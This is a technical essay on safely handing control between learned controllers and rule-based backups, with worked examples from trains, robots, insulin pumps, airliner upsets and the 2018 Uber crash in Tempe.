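Simplex replaces the controller for a while, whereas an action filter replaces only individual actions, so the learned controller regains control at the next step if its next proposal is acceptable. Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022), in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, used such a filter to train a neural network on a real car one-tenth the size of a Formula 1 car. They divided the track into a fine grid of positions and headings and began by treating every state on the track as safe. A program then removed each state from which no steering angle led to another safe state, and repeated this until no such states remained. If the network's action would have led outside the remaining set, a simple rule-based controller steered towards the centre line instead.

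The car learned to drive in two laps without crashing, which took about ten minutes including pauses for computation. In simulation, networks trained this way completed 95% of test laps on one track once the filter was removed, against 70% for conventionally trained networks, so even the better networks still needed a filter. The construction also does not guarantee that the rule-based controller picks a safe steering angle. A state stays in the set if at least one angle is safe, but the controller does not use the set to choose its angle. The recoverable set in Simplex avoids this problem because it is defined by the actions of the actual backup.

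How the designers treat the replaced actions affects what the network learns from the filter. Phan and colleagues compared two treatments on a simulated inverted pendulum, a pole that the controller must keep upright. When they replaced each unrecoverable action and trained the network on the replacement, the network produced unrecoverable actions in all 1,000 test runs. When they instead kept the unrecoverable action in the training data, penalized it, and ended the run, the network produced none. Both training algorithms they tried gave the same result. Evans and colleagues also penalized their network at each intervention, as did Aksjonov and Kyrki in the left-turn simulation. A working filter can therefore hide a poor controller, which may perform worse than its record suggests if the filter fails.

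A shield is a filter with a formal safety guarantee. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) start from the most permissive safe controller, which lists every action in each state that can keep the system safe forever. If the learned controller's action is on the list, the shield passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, the shield substitutes an action from the list, which in their version is the one closest to the original. The guarantee does not depend on how the learned controller works, so that controller can be a black box.

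Combining two such lists can leave no safe action, even when each obstacle is avoidable on its own. If one obstacle leaves only a left turn safe and another leaves only a right turn, the combined list is empty and the shield has no safe action to select. Corsi and colleagues therefore remove every state with an empty list, then every action that could lead to such a state, and repeat until no dead ends remain. The same would apply to any handover that merges restrictions from two controllers, because the two sets may be impossible to satisfy together even if each is workable alone.

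A braking-path check does not need a map of the recoverable set. At each decision, the supervisor predicts the path the vehicle would take if it braked now, and allows driving to continue only while that whole path is safe. Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation*, applied this check to a one-wheeled self-balancing board. The board's balance controller is a closed commercial product, and they steered the board with a moving weight and a spinning wheel. They measured parts of the board's behaviour on real hardware but tested the supervisor only in simulation, on 500 versions of the board driving around a person in a small arena. The driving decisions come from written rules with fitted models, so the study provides evidence about the braking check but not about neural networks.

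A supervisor that used average values for the board's behaviour completed 84.0% of its missions safely and left the safe area or came too close to the person in 7.2%. A more cautious version planned for the worst-case stopping distance, added safety margins, and updated its estimate of the tyre's friction as it went. It completed 92.6% safely and had one of these violations in 1.8%. Planning for the worst-case stopping distance seems to account for most of the reduction in violations, because that change alone reduced the rate to 2.2%.

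The check depends on an accurate model of braking. At 0.35 m/s, the fitted model predicts a stopping distance of 0.53 m, while a simpler model based on a fixed braking force predicts 0.13 m. With the simpler model and full-strength turning, the supervisor had violations in 67.2% of missions. When Harwani and colleagues changed the simulated board so that shifting the weight altered its acceleration instead of its speed, both the average and the cautious supervisor failed in at least 99% of missions. They consider measuring the real braking response the most safety-critical work remaining.

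### The SafeHandover theorem

The guarantees so far are for a fixed safety requirement. A robot exploring unknown ground discovers new obstacles as it moves, so each new view requires a new shield, which may be unable to guarantee safety from the robot's current position. Corsi and colleagues treat this as a handover problem and present an algorithm, SafeHandover, with a proof.

The robot sees only a small square around itself. The algorithm treats everything outside that square as unsafe, so any shield built for this view can keep the robot safe indefinitely on ground it has already seen. At the next step, the algorithm builds a shield for the new view and checks whether that shield can handle the robot's current state. If so, the new shield takes over. Otherwise, the old shield stays in use, and the algorithm tracks the robot's position within the old view until a later shield passes the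 check.

The theorem states that every action the algorithm allows leads to a safe state under any disturbance within the modelled limits, and that at least one allowed action will exist at the next step. It assumes that a valid shield existed at the start and that all obstacles are stationary, including those the robot has not seen. The proof has two cases. If the new shield has taken over, the algorithm has just checked that the robot's state is within that shield's range. If the old shield is still in use, its guarantee still holds because nothing has moved since the robot saw that ground. The second case fails if obstacles move, as they do at a level crossing or road junction, because something may have entered an area that the old view shows as empty.

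This handover is between two computed shields, and the learned controller keeps proposing actions throughout, so the theorem does not cover a transfer from a rule-based to a learned controller. The order of events is still useful for other handovers. The outgoing shield stays in force until the incoming one has passed a test on the actual state, so the robot always has a shield. Each shield is memoryless, which is sufficient for a fixed set of safe states, but SafeHandover has to store which shield is in use, the view it was built for and the robot's position in that view.

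Corsi and colleagues tested the method on 70 randomly generated navigation problems at each of three grid sizes. The learned controller had the whole map, and the shield had only the local square. They precomputed one shield for each grid cell, which took between about 3 and 19 minutes, and combined these during the run, because precomputing one for every combination of obstacles would have meant 2⁴⁰⁰ calculations even on the coarsest grid. Combining shields was up to five times faster than computing each new one from scratch, but it still took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step on average. The simulated robot acts every 0.1 seconds, so the slower cases would be too slow for a real robot. The robot also sometimes got stuck, which is consistent with the theorem because standing still can be safe.

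### A braking rule without memory

Many simple supervisors have no separate reverse test. They apply the brake while a condition holds and release it when the condition stops holding. Take a supervisor that must stop a train before a fixed point and brakes whenever the remaining distance is no more than

*D*(*v*) = 3*v* + *v*² / (2 × 0.8).

The first term is the distance the train travels in the 3 seconds allowed for the brakes to take effect, and the second is the stopping distance after that, at a cautious deceleration of 0.8 m/s². At 20 m/s this gives 60 + 250 = 310 m, so the supervisor commands the brake with 310 m left.

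Suppose the brakes are better than assumed and the train slows at 1.2 m/s². After *x* metres of braking, *v*² = 400 − 2.4*x*, and the remaining distance is 250 − *x*. The rule releases the brake when the remaining distance exceeds *D*(*v*):

250 − *x* > 3*v* + (400 − 2.4*x*) / 1.6 = 3*v* + 250 − 1.5*x*,

which simplifies to *x* > 6*v*. Solving this together with the equation for *v*² gives *x* ≈ 84 m. The supervisor releases the brake at about 14 m/s with 166 m left, although the train still has to stop.

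At that moment the train is exactly at the threshold, so if it coasts any further, the rule triggers the brake again. If the brakes release fully each time and need another 3 seconds to take effect, the train brakes in several separate applications as it approaches the stopping point.

| Brake application | Speed when the brake bites | Speed at release | Distance left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
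| 1 | 20.0 m/s | 14.1 m/s | 166 m |
| 2 | 14.1 m/s | 8.6 m/s | 72 m |
| 3 | 8.6 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 22 m |
| 4 | 4.0 m/s | 1.0 m/s | 4 m |

The rule is safe in this idealised case because each release leaves enough room for another 3-second delay and a stop at only 0.8 m/s². Dropping the 3-second term once the brakes are on would be a mistake, even though the delay is then over. The rule would release the brake almost at once, with about 250 m left at 20 m/s, and the delay would return with the next application.

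If the brake is held to standstill, the train stops after 400 / 2.4 = 167 m, 83 m short of the point. Early release avoids an unnecessary stop when the train only needed to slow down, for instance because the signal ahead has cleared in the meantime. Each unnecessary stop delays the train, which then needs some procedure to start again. The measured deceleration also supports early release, because it is evidence that the original estimate was too cautious.

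One reason to keep holding the brake is that the rule cannot distinguish a train whose problem has been resolved from one whose controller will cause the same problem again. A learned controller that approached the point too fast at 20 m/s may do so again if it gets the train back at 14 m/s with the same fault. The release also depends on measurements taken during heavy braking, when they are least reliable. A wheel that slides on a wet rail turns too slowly, so a speed reading based on it is too low. With 240 m left at a true speed of 20 m/s, a reading of 17 m/s gives *D* = 232 m, and the rule releases the brake. If the train then needs 3 seconds to brake again and slows at only 0.8 m/s², it stops 70 m past the point. A latch that holds the brake until the train stops avoids this error if it can reliably detect the stop.

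A compromise is to release the brake early but with a margin. If the rule keeps braking until the remaining distance exceeds *D*(*v*) by 50 m, it releases the brake at 7.4 m/s with 106 m left. The train can then coast for nearly 7 seconds before the rule brakes again. This is the same remedy as the rover's extra 0.4 m, and it requires the supervisor to store only whether it is already braking. The sliding wheel is still a danger, but it now takes a larger error to cause a release.

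For a trip, I would regard standstill as the right default, and for a routine speed correction the margin.

 After a trip, nobody yet knows why the train broke its limit, whereas small speed corrections are part of normal running.

### Rapid alternation and dwell time

If the test for switching to the backup and the test for switching back use the same boundary, control can alternate between the learned controller and the backup at almost every time step. The learned controller pushes the system towards the boundary, the backup pushes it away, and neither stays in control long enough to complete a manoeuvre. On a train, this makes braking jerky and prevents the brakes from reaching full force.

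Alternation can also make a system unstable even if each controller would be stable alone. Adhikary and Dey warn of this when a design switches between several backups, and they note that merely changing how often a controller runs can cause unstable behaviour for a time. The usual analysis gives each controller a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else, like a measure of the remaining error. Suppose that *V* shrinks at a rate of at least *λ* under either controller, and that changing from one controller's function to the other's multiplies the value by at most *μ*. After *N* switches in a time *T*,

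*V*(*T*) ≤ *μ*ᴺ × exp(−*λT*) × *V*(0) = exp(*N* ln *μ* − *λT*) × *V*(0).

The error dies away if the decay outweighs the jumps, which requires the average time between switches, *T*/*N*, to satisfy

*T*/*N* > ln *μ* / *λ*.

This is the average dwell time condition. With *μ* = 4 and *λ* = 0.5 per second, the average time between switches must exceed 1.386 / 0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds. If the system switches every second, the bound on *V* grows by a factor of 2.4 with each switch, and if it switches every 5 seconds, the bound falls to about a third. A system that switches faster than the condition allows may still be stable, but this argument no longer proves it. A minimum dwell time is stricter and simpler because it requires the same wait after every switch, while the average version allows a few quick switches if longer intervals make up for them.

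A safety system must apply the whole wait before the backup returns control to the learned controller. If the learned controller also had to keep control for at least 2.8 seconds, the backup could not intervene if the system began to leave the recoverable set during that time. A full cycle consists of two switches and must last more than 5.5 seconds. If the learned controller runs for only half a second each time before the forward test stops it, the backup must therefore keep control for more than 5 seconds.

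The formula also requires a known rate of decay under both controllers. Engineers can establish this rate for a backup designed with a Lyapunov function, but Adhikary and Dey point out that such a function is hard to find for a learned controller. The 2.8-second dwell time would be justified for switching between two verified backups, but for a neural network only if someone had proved the decay rate. Without that proof, a dwell time is still a sensible way to limit switching back and forth, but engineers have to justify its length by testing.

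In Harwani and colleagues' simulations, the number of safety brakings varied widely between missions with the average-value supervisor. The median mission had one, but the mean was 4.4 and the worst 1% of missions had 82 or more. The cautious supervisor had a median of 2 and a mean of 2.5. Frequent braking also weakens the mathematical guarantee. For each braking, the proof allows a probability of up to 4.6% that the board strays further sideways than its margin covers, and these probabilities are added up over the mission. After 22 brakings the sum exceeds 100%, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

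## Internal memory the next controller does not receive

A controller's next command often depends on its internal memory as well as the current reading. If the incoming controller starts with its memory empty, the brake force can change at the handover even though nothing about the train has changed.

### The integral term

The simplest example is the proportional-integral controller, a standard design throughout industry. Its command is

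*u* = *K*ₚ × *e* + *I*.

Here *e* is the error, such as the amount by which a train exceeds its target speed, and *K*ₚ is a fixed gain. *I* is the integral, a scaled running total of past errors. The controller needs it because the proportional term is zero when the error is zero. On a long downhill stretch, a train needs constant braking just to hold its speed, so the integral grows until it supplies all of that braking and the error is zero.

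Suppose the outgoing controller is commanding 0.6 of full braking, with an error of 1 and *K*ₚ = 0.2. The proportional term supplies 0.2 and the integral the other 0.4. An identical controller that takes over with *I* = 0 commands only 0.2. If its integral grows by 0.1 per second at this error, the command takes 4 seconds to return to 0.6, while a train at 20 m/s covers almost 80 m. If the new controller starts with *I* = 0.4 instead, the command stays at 0.6.

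If the outgoing controller has settled, losing its integral means losing the whole command, because the error is zero and only the integral contributes. A new controller whose integral starts at zero would therefore release the brake on a train that was holding its speed downhill. The fault is hard to detect from inside the controller, because zero is a normal value for the integral on level track.

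### Bumpless transfer

Engineers call a switch without a jump in the command bumpless transfer. For a proportional-integral controller it takes one subtraction. The incoming controller reads the last command and the current error, and sets

*I* = *u*(old) − *K*ₚ × *e* = 0.6 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.4.

A common variant, called tracking, keeps repeating this calculation while the incoming controller is on standby, so the right value is ready whenever the switch happens.

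Another method moves the running total out of the controllers. Each controller works out only how much the command should change, and one shared integrator adds up the changes. *Practical Active Disturbance Rejection Control* (2019) describes a test of this method that switched between a proportional-integral controller and a controller that estimates disturbances and cancels them. The command stayed smooth whether the switch came while the system was steady or partway through a change. On a train, such an integrator could sit beside the brake and keep its value whichever controller was in charge.

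A controller with many internal values cannot set them all from the last command, which is a single number. *Data-driven stabilization of an oscillating flow with LTI controllers* (2024) deals with this in two steps. When a new controller joins the one already running, the existing controller keeps its internal state. The combined controller runs until the disturbance from the change has died away, and then a simplified version takes over, with internal values calculated from a stretch of the past signal.

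Some controllers move between discrete states, such as "tripped" and "running normally", and have no continuous command to match. *Assured Mission Adaptation of UAVs* (2021), on software for unmanned aircraft, uses a function that converts the old controller's current state into a starting state for the new one. The function must cover every state the old controller can be in. The designers also write a transition requirement, which restricts when the old controller may stop and the new one may start. If this method were applied to trains, designers would have to decide in advance what "tripped, not yet at a standstill" becomes in the new controller, and a message would have to carry that state across.

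Bumpless transfer preserves the previous controller's command even when it is wrong. Suppose a failing controller commands 0.1 when the train needs 0.6. The same subtraction gives *I* = 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the new controller starts by cancelling half of its response to the error. In a Simplex design, the backup takes over because the learned controller's command is dangerous, so it should not inherit that command. For a brake, a more sensible starting point is the larger of the inherited command and the one the new controller would give on its own.

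Even a correct command does not record that a trip occurred. Bumpless transfer preserves the braking at the moment of the switch but loses the latch, because an integral of 0.4 begins to fall as soon as the train is below its target speed. This matters less in the electrical circuit simulated in *Finite-time and bumpless transfer control of asynchronously switched systems* (2024), where a jump in the controller's output could burn out components and a smooth command is a safety goal in its own right.

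Sometimes the equipment makes a smooth transfer impossible. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (2026) reports measurements on the G1, a commercial humanoid robot, as it passed from the manufacturer's walking controller to a separately trained dance controller. The manufacturer's software accepts outside commands only from a damped state, which the robot takes 120 to 210 milliseconds to enter. After that, outside commands get through within about 3 milliseconds. The motor forces are therefore discontinuous however carefully the dance controller sets its own memory. An older way of taking control was worse because it disabled the manufacturer's software until someone switched the power off and on. This is a rare example of a measured handover to a learned controller on real hardware, although a fifth of a second's disruption is much less serious for a stage robot than for a train.

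### Two airliners after the autopilot disconnected

People who take over from an automatic controller can also miss its accumulated corrections. On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific when its outer right engine lost power. The uneven thrust turned and rolled the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot countered by turning the control wheel left, which moved the ailerons and spoilers on the wings. The autopilot could not use the rudder, which corrects uneven thrust more efficiently.

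NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the American accident investigators, reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | about 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | about 20° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left, the autopilot's limit | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
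| 10:14:33 | about 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left, autopilot disconnected | 64° right |

The aircraft looked stable for more than a minute while the autopilot used up all the control it had. The autopilot then stayed at or near its limit for another 67 seconds as the roll to the right developed. The captain, watching the airspeed fall, disconnected the autopilot to get the nose down faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within 3 to 4 seconds. The aircraft rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before he could stabilise it. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

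The aircraft was already banked at 64° and the autopilot's correction was no longer enough when the wheel returned, so the wheel's return did not cause the upset. The loss of information mattered more. Apart from the airspeed, the wheel's growing deflection was the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse, and the captain did not normally include it in his instrument scan. The NTSB gives the probable cause as his preoccupation with the engine fault and his failure to monitor the instruments. It also cites over-reliance on the autopilot, which "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control.

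Boeing's training manual contained a procedure that would have exposed the correction before the handover. After an engine failure, the pilot should add thrust, trim the rudder until the wheel is roughly central, and only then disconnect the autopilot. Rudder trim stays where the pilot sets it, so the correction no longer depends on the autopilot. The crew did not follow this procedure. An alert when the autopilot reached its limit would also have given them 67 seconds' notice. The same signal would be useful to any incoming controller, because a command alone does not show whether the outgoing controller had any force left in reserve.

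On Air France flight 447, the aircraft's protections changed at almost the same time as its controller. The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when its airspeed readings began to disagree, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes. According to the 2012 final report by BEA, the French investigation bureau, this caused the autopilot and automatic thrust to disconnect, and a copilot took the controls. It also caused the flight control computers to change from "normal law" to "alternate law", which convert stick movements into control surface movements in different ways. Normal law prevents a stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back, while alternate law provides only a stall warning.

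Separate computers, each with its own checks, reacted to the same faulty speeds, so the autopilot's disconnection was not what removed the protection. But the pilots' task and the limits on what they could safely do changed within seconds of each other. The other copilot mentioned "alternate law protections" 11 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, so at least one of them had seen the indication. The crew never recognised that the aircraft had stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

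The stall warning on this aircraft also had no memory. When all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the computers treat the readings of the wing's angle to the airflow as invalid, and the warning stops. In the accident, it sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the angle was above 40° and the aircraft was still stalled. When the copilot later correctly pushed the nose down, the speeds became valid again and the warning returned. A latch could have kept the warning on until a valid reading showed that the stall was over, but it would also have prolonged any false warning, which the 60-knot rule was meant to prevent.

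The way the A330 handles engine thrust is a better model for a handover. If the automatic thrust disconnects by itself, a function called thrust lock holds the engines at their last setting. A message flashes and a chime sounds every five seconds until a pilot moves the thrust levers or presses the disconnect button. This is bumpless transfer with an alert, so the pilots keep the last thrust setting and learn that nothing is adjusting it any more.

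### Hidden states and windows of past readings

Many learned controllers have a memory that is much harder to transfer than an integral. A recurrent network keeps a hidden state, a set of numbers that it updates with every new reading. In the notation of *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026),

*h*(*t*+1) = *f*(*h*(*t*), *o*(*t*)) and *a*(*t*) = *π*(*o*(*t*), *h*(*t*)),

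where *o* is the observation, *h* the hidden state and *a* the action. The hidden state summarises the past, as an integral does, but it often consists of hundreds of numbers to which no engineer has assigned a meaning. The subtraction used for an integral fails here. Many hidden states produce the same brake command now and different commands a second later, so the last command does not determine which one is right. A rule-based supervisor also has no hidden state of this kind to pass on.

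Other networks read a window of recent observations. If a network needs the last 20 readings and receives 10 a second, an empty window takes 2 seconds to fill with real data. A window is easier to hand over than a hidden state because it contains ordinary sensor readings that other equipment on the train can record.

Designers usually start a hidden state at zero. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) describes a typical arrangement for a robot arm, in which the hidden state is zero at the start of each training episode and carries through to the end, even when the training program splits the episode into segments. The network therefore receives a zero state only with the readings of a task that has just begun. If such a network took over a train already braking from 30 m/s, with its hidden state at zero, it would receive a combination of state and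 readings that never occurred in training.

An experiment in *Shared Modular Recurrence in Contextual MDPs for Universal Morphology Control* (2025) suggests how much an empty memory can matter. The researchers trained recurrent networks to control robots with different body shapes, then reset the hidden state to zeros at every one of the first 100 time steps of each run. The robots performed poorly during those steps and afterwards recovered to as much as their usual reward per step. This test is harsher than a normal takeover, because the network could not begin to rebuild its memory until the resets stopped. The recovery is encouraging, but it would not help a train that brakes weakly for the first few seconds, because the train cannot regain the stopping distance it has lost.

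*Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) compared remedies for this problem in programs that play video games. These programs save sequences of past play and train on them later. A sequence from the middle of a game needs a hidden state to start from, which can be all zeros or the state saved when the program originally played that part of the game. The researchers can also use burn-in, in which the network first runs through the opening part of the sequence only to build up its hidden state.

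According to Vitalab's (2020) summary, zeros distorted the network's estimates most, although the effect was weaker by the end of a sequence because the network had time to recover. The saved state worked better overall. Burn-in did not seem to reduce the distortion but improved the final score. The resulting program quadrupled the previous best result on a standard set of 57 Atari games.

In a handover, saving the hidden state corresponds to passing it on, which works only if the same network resumes control. Even then the state can be out of date, because a network that has trained further since the save may use the saved values differently. Neural Simplex would have this problem with a recurrent network, since it retrains the network while the backup is in control. Burn-in corresponds to letting the network build up its hidden state in hot standby.

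Hot standby requires only time from the outgoing controller, so it is the more promising remedy when that controller follows written rules. But the evidence for it is indirect, because the experiments involved training on games, not controlling a brake. Some networks take their own previous action as an input. During standby, this input has to be the brake command actually in force, or the network builds up a memory of braking that never happened.

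### Training on takeover states

A full memory is not enough if the network has never trained on the situation it inherits. A network that controlled the train from the start of every training run would have no experience of an emergency brake that another controller had already applied. *Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (2025) explains that a robot trained to imitate people learns which actions go with the observations in the demonstrations, and its performance can degrade when new observations are very different. The paper recommends measuring this difference to help a human operator decide when to step in. The same measurement could also help keep a learned controller from taking over in a state too different from those it trained on.

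Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, tested takeovers directly, using networks that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. They used several existing methods to retrain the networks not to carry out one prohibited task, such as turning on a stove. They then let the original network begin the task and transferred control to a retrained one partway through. Some retrained networks never turned on the stove when they had control from the start, but turned it on in nearly every run after an early takeover and in every run after a midway takeover. Others left their prohibited task unfinished but dropped the bottle the robot was holding.

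The researchers' own method, SAFI, starts from recordings of the prohibited task. It replaces every recorded action with an instruction to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is. The network trains on these edited recordings and on unaltered recordings of permitted tasks. The table gives average results after a takeover on three groups of tasks.

| Network that takes over | Completes the prohibited task | Physical incident, such as a dropped object | Commands reach the controller's limits |
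|---|---|---|---|
| Original, not retrained | 99.7% | 12.1% | 0% |
| Trained away from the prohibited actions | 12.2% | 16.3% | 100% |
| Trained to return to a home position | 11.6% | 4.1% | 0% |
| SAFI, trained to hold still from every recorded state | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

Task completion is a poor measure of safety, as the second row shows. That network usually failed to finish the prohibited task, but it produced extreme commands in every run and more physical incidents than the original. A further test confirmed that the holding examples were responsible for SAFI's result. Without them, the network completed the prohibited task in at least 99.7% of runs on the two groups tested. Without the recordings of permitted tasks, it lost all its other skills. With both, it succeeded at 96.9% of permitted tasks in one group and 93.1% in the other.

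These results come from simulations, and Liu and colleagues used only tasks for which a simple scripted hold was already known to be safe. Both controllers in each takeover were learned. For trains, the result still supports starting many training runs with the brake already on, at various speeds and braking forces, and making continued braking the correct action until the release condition holds. Even with this training, the network would need the trip as an input, because it cannot learn to distinguish cases whose inputs are identical.

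Robotics researchers have begun to include such starting points in training. *PingpongDuo* (2026) describes humanoid robots that play table tennis doubles with one network for footwork and another for strokes. Each network trains from the postures and speeds that the other leaves the robot in. When the robot switches networks, it keeps its control history and does not return to a standard pose. The system has played rallies on real hardware.

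*FARL* (2026) uses takeovers to help a network practise the later stages of a task. A frozen older network acts first and hands over to the new one if a readiness test passes. If the program cannot evaluate the test, no handover happens. The chance of starting this way falls steadily from 50% to zero over the first 80% of training, after which the new network always acts from the beginning of the task. This schedule suits a network that will always be used that way. A network meant to take over from another controller should keep practising takeovers until training ends, because later training without them may weaken what it learned.

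An alternative is to bring the machine into a state that the incoming network already handles. In *SkillWeave* (2026), the outgoing network generates several possible next movements, and the program selects the one that ends closest to the starting states in the next network's demonstrations. It repeats this until the robot is near enough, then transfers control. *ELEVATE* (2026) applies written entry conditions to a four-legged robot. For example, before the robot may switch to its wall-support controller, it must have stood still for a full second, 0.12 to 0.20 m from the wall, nearly square to it and with its arm put away. If the conditions fail, the active controller stays in charge and the program records the refusal. The one-second wait comes before the switch, unlike a dwell time, and confirms that the state is steady.

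Both methods depend on an outgoing controller that still works properly. *Skill Composition for Legged Robot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier research on joining skills assumes the outgoing skill can finish. If it is interrupted, the next controller may inherit any state. A safety intervention is such an interruption. Entry conditions therefore suit the return from a rule-based supervisor to a learned controller, because a stopped or slow train can wait until they are met. In the other direction, the supervisor must be able to start from any state in which the learned controller might fail.

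### Old memory that should be cleared

It is not always right to transfer as much memory as possible. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a single recurrent network controls both walking and parkour moves on a legged robot. When the network was trained without transitions between the two, its hidden state stayed in the range associated with walking when the robot reached an obstacle, and the robot kept walking or stepped in place. After training on transitions, the hidden state moved into the parkour range when the terrain required it.

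*DeRail* (2026) studies robots that receive a new instruction partway through a task, and tests all 90 ordered pairs of ten tasks. If a network builds up context during a run, the researchers deliberately clear it at the switch, so the network starts the new task from the current observation alone. They chose this as part of the test setup, and it is not evidence that clearing the context works better than keeping it.

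A controller's memory can hold both facts about the machine and intentions from the old task. Facts such as slippery rails or a trip 10 seconds ago remain relevant under any controller, but a half-finished plan to speed up may be harmful. A network's hidden state mixes the two, and nobody has a reliable way to separate them. This is a good reason to store safety facts outside the network, as labelled values it receives as inputs, so that engineers can clear the hidden state without erasing the record of the trip.

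### Insulin pumps

Insulin pumps store one such fact as a single number called insulin on board, an estimate of how much insulin from earlier doses is still active in the body. A blood glucose reading does not show this amount. *Novel Bluetooth-Enabled Tubeless Insulin Pump* gives the example of a pump that calculates insulin on board as falling steadily to zero over 4 hours. Two hours after a dose of 10 units, 5 units remain, and the pump subtracts them from the next correction dose it suggests. If the patient would otherwise need 6 units to correct their glucose, the pump suggests 1.

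Resetting Tandem Diabetes' t:slim X2 pump stops all deliveries and sets insulin on board to 0 units, according to the company's *Pump Reset Alarm*, but the insulin remains in the body. The company tells patients not to rely on the displayed amount straight after a reset and to ask a clinician how long to wait. In the example above, the pump would suggest all 6 units, 5 more than it should. The reset also affects an alert for too much insulin within an hour, which patients should not rely on for the next 60 minutes. *Pump & IOB Reset Alarm on the Tandem Mobi System* describes the same loss of the insulin-on-board figure in another of the company's pumps.

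Medtronic's *Active Insulin cleared* likewise warns that the pump's dose calculator leaves out insulin tracked before a restart. It says patients can still find the time and size of their last dose in the pump's daily history, but the calculator doesn't use that record. A replacement pump would probably have the same gap, since it did not deliver the earlier doses, but the manufacturers' notices only cover resets of the same pump.

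The displayed zero is the most avoidable part of the problem. Zero is a valid amount, so it indicates that no insulin is active when the pump has no information about active insulin. It would be more accurate for the pump to display "unknown" and block automatic dose suggestions. Patients would then have to work out more of the dose themselves during the wait, which is a real burden for someone who needs a dose with a meal, but they are already warned not to trust the number.

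Pumps that adjust themselves also store a longer history, which patients must sometimes erase. *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* discusses a change from standard insulin to a type twice as concentrated. The Omnipod 5 sets its automatic background doses from the patient's total daily insulin over the last four or five pods, which are the pump's disposable units. If that history remained after the change, the pump would keep delivering the old volume, which would then contain twice as much insulin, so the patient has to reset the controller first.

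Medtronic's 780G limits this kind of erasure. MiniMed's *Clearing active insulin* explains that patients who practised with the pump before filling it with insulin must clear the practice doses from its memory, and that the option then disappears permanently. A later change to concentrated insulin may therefore require a full factory reset. The pump then needs 48 hours of new insulin history before its automatic mode can start, and the patient controls the doses manually until then.

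## Automatic braking in cars when another system is driving

Many new cars have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which detects an imminent collision, usually with radar and a camera, and applies the brakes if the driver does not react. When a company adds an automated driving system to such a car, two systems can brake in an emergency, each with its own sensors and its own estimate of what is ahead. The designers need an arbitration rule to determine which command reaches the brakes when the two disagree.

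The rule must specify which system may release the brakes as well as which may apply them. The cautious choice is to use the harder braking command, but the car then brakes for false alarms from either system. Car makers design AEB for a human driver who has failed to react, so it may brake hard for an obstacle that the automated system is already steering around, and the driver behind may not expect it. The NTSB's report on a fatal collision in Tempe, Arizona, lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated test cars. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The report does not blame needless braking for these, but they make Uber's concern about it easier to understand.

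### The Uber collision in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Uber's automated driving system was driving a Volvo XC90 through Tempe at about 70 km/h. The car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data.

| Time to impact | Speed | Event |
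|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detects the woman; the system classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, registers an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification changes several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
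| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | Unknown object partly in the car's path; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | Bicycle fully in the car's path; steering around it is no longer possible, and the system suppresses braking |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | Suppression ends; the system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The operator takes the wheel, which disengages the system |
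| 0.7 s after impact | 60 km/h | The operator brakes |

The system first detected the woman from more than 100 m away, and the car could have stopped in about 30 m. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it ignored her earlier positions and predicted her path from scratch. It treated an unknown object as stationary and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. These restarts were like resetting a controller's integral to zero several times in three seconds, although they happened inside a single controller.

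Uber deliberately suppressed emergency braking to reduce the risk of extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It defined an emergency as a situation that required a deceleration above 7 m/s², or a deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. When the system detected one, it withheld braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when this delay began. If the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits after the delay, the system braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

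Rough arithmetic shows how much each of these choices mattered. When the suppression began, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s, about 22 m from the point of impact. The table gives the speed it would have had at that point if it had started braking immediately, at up to 7 m/s².

| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 63 km/h |
| Deceleration builds up at 5 m/s³ | 56 km/h |
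| Deceleration builds up at 20 m/s³ | 38 km/h |
| Full 7 m/s² immediately | 29 km/h |

Removing the suppression alone would have achieved little, because deceleration increasing at 5 m/s³ takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², which is longer than the car had. This calculation leaves out delays in the brake hardware and the extra time a slower car would have given the woman to get across.

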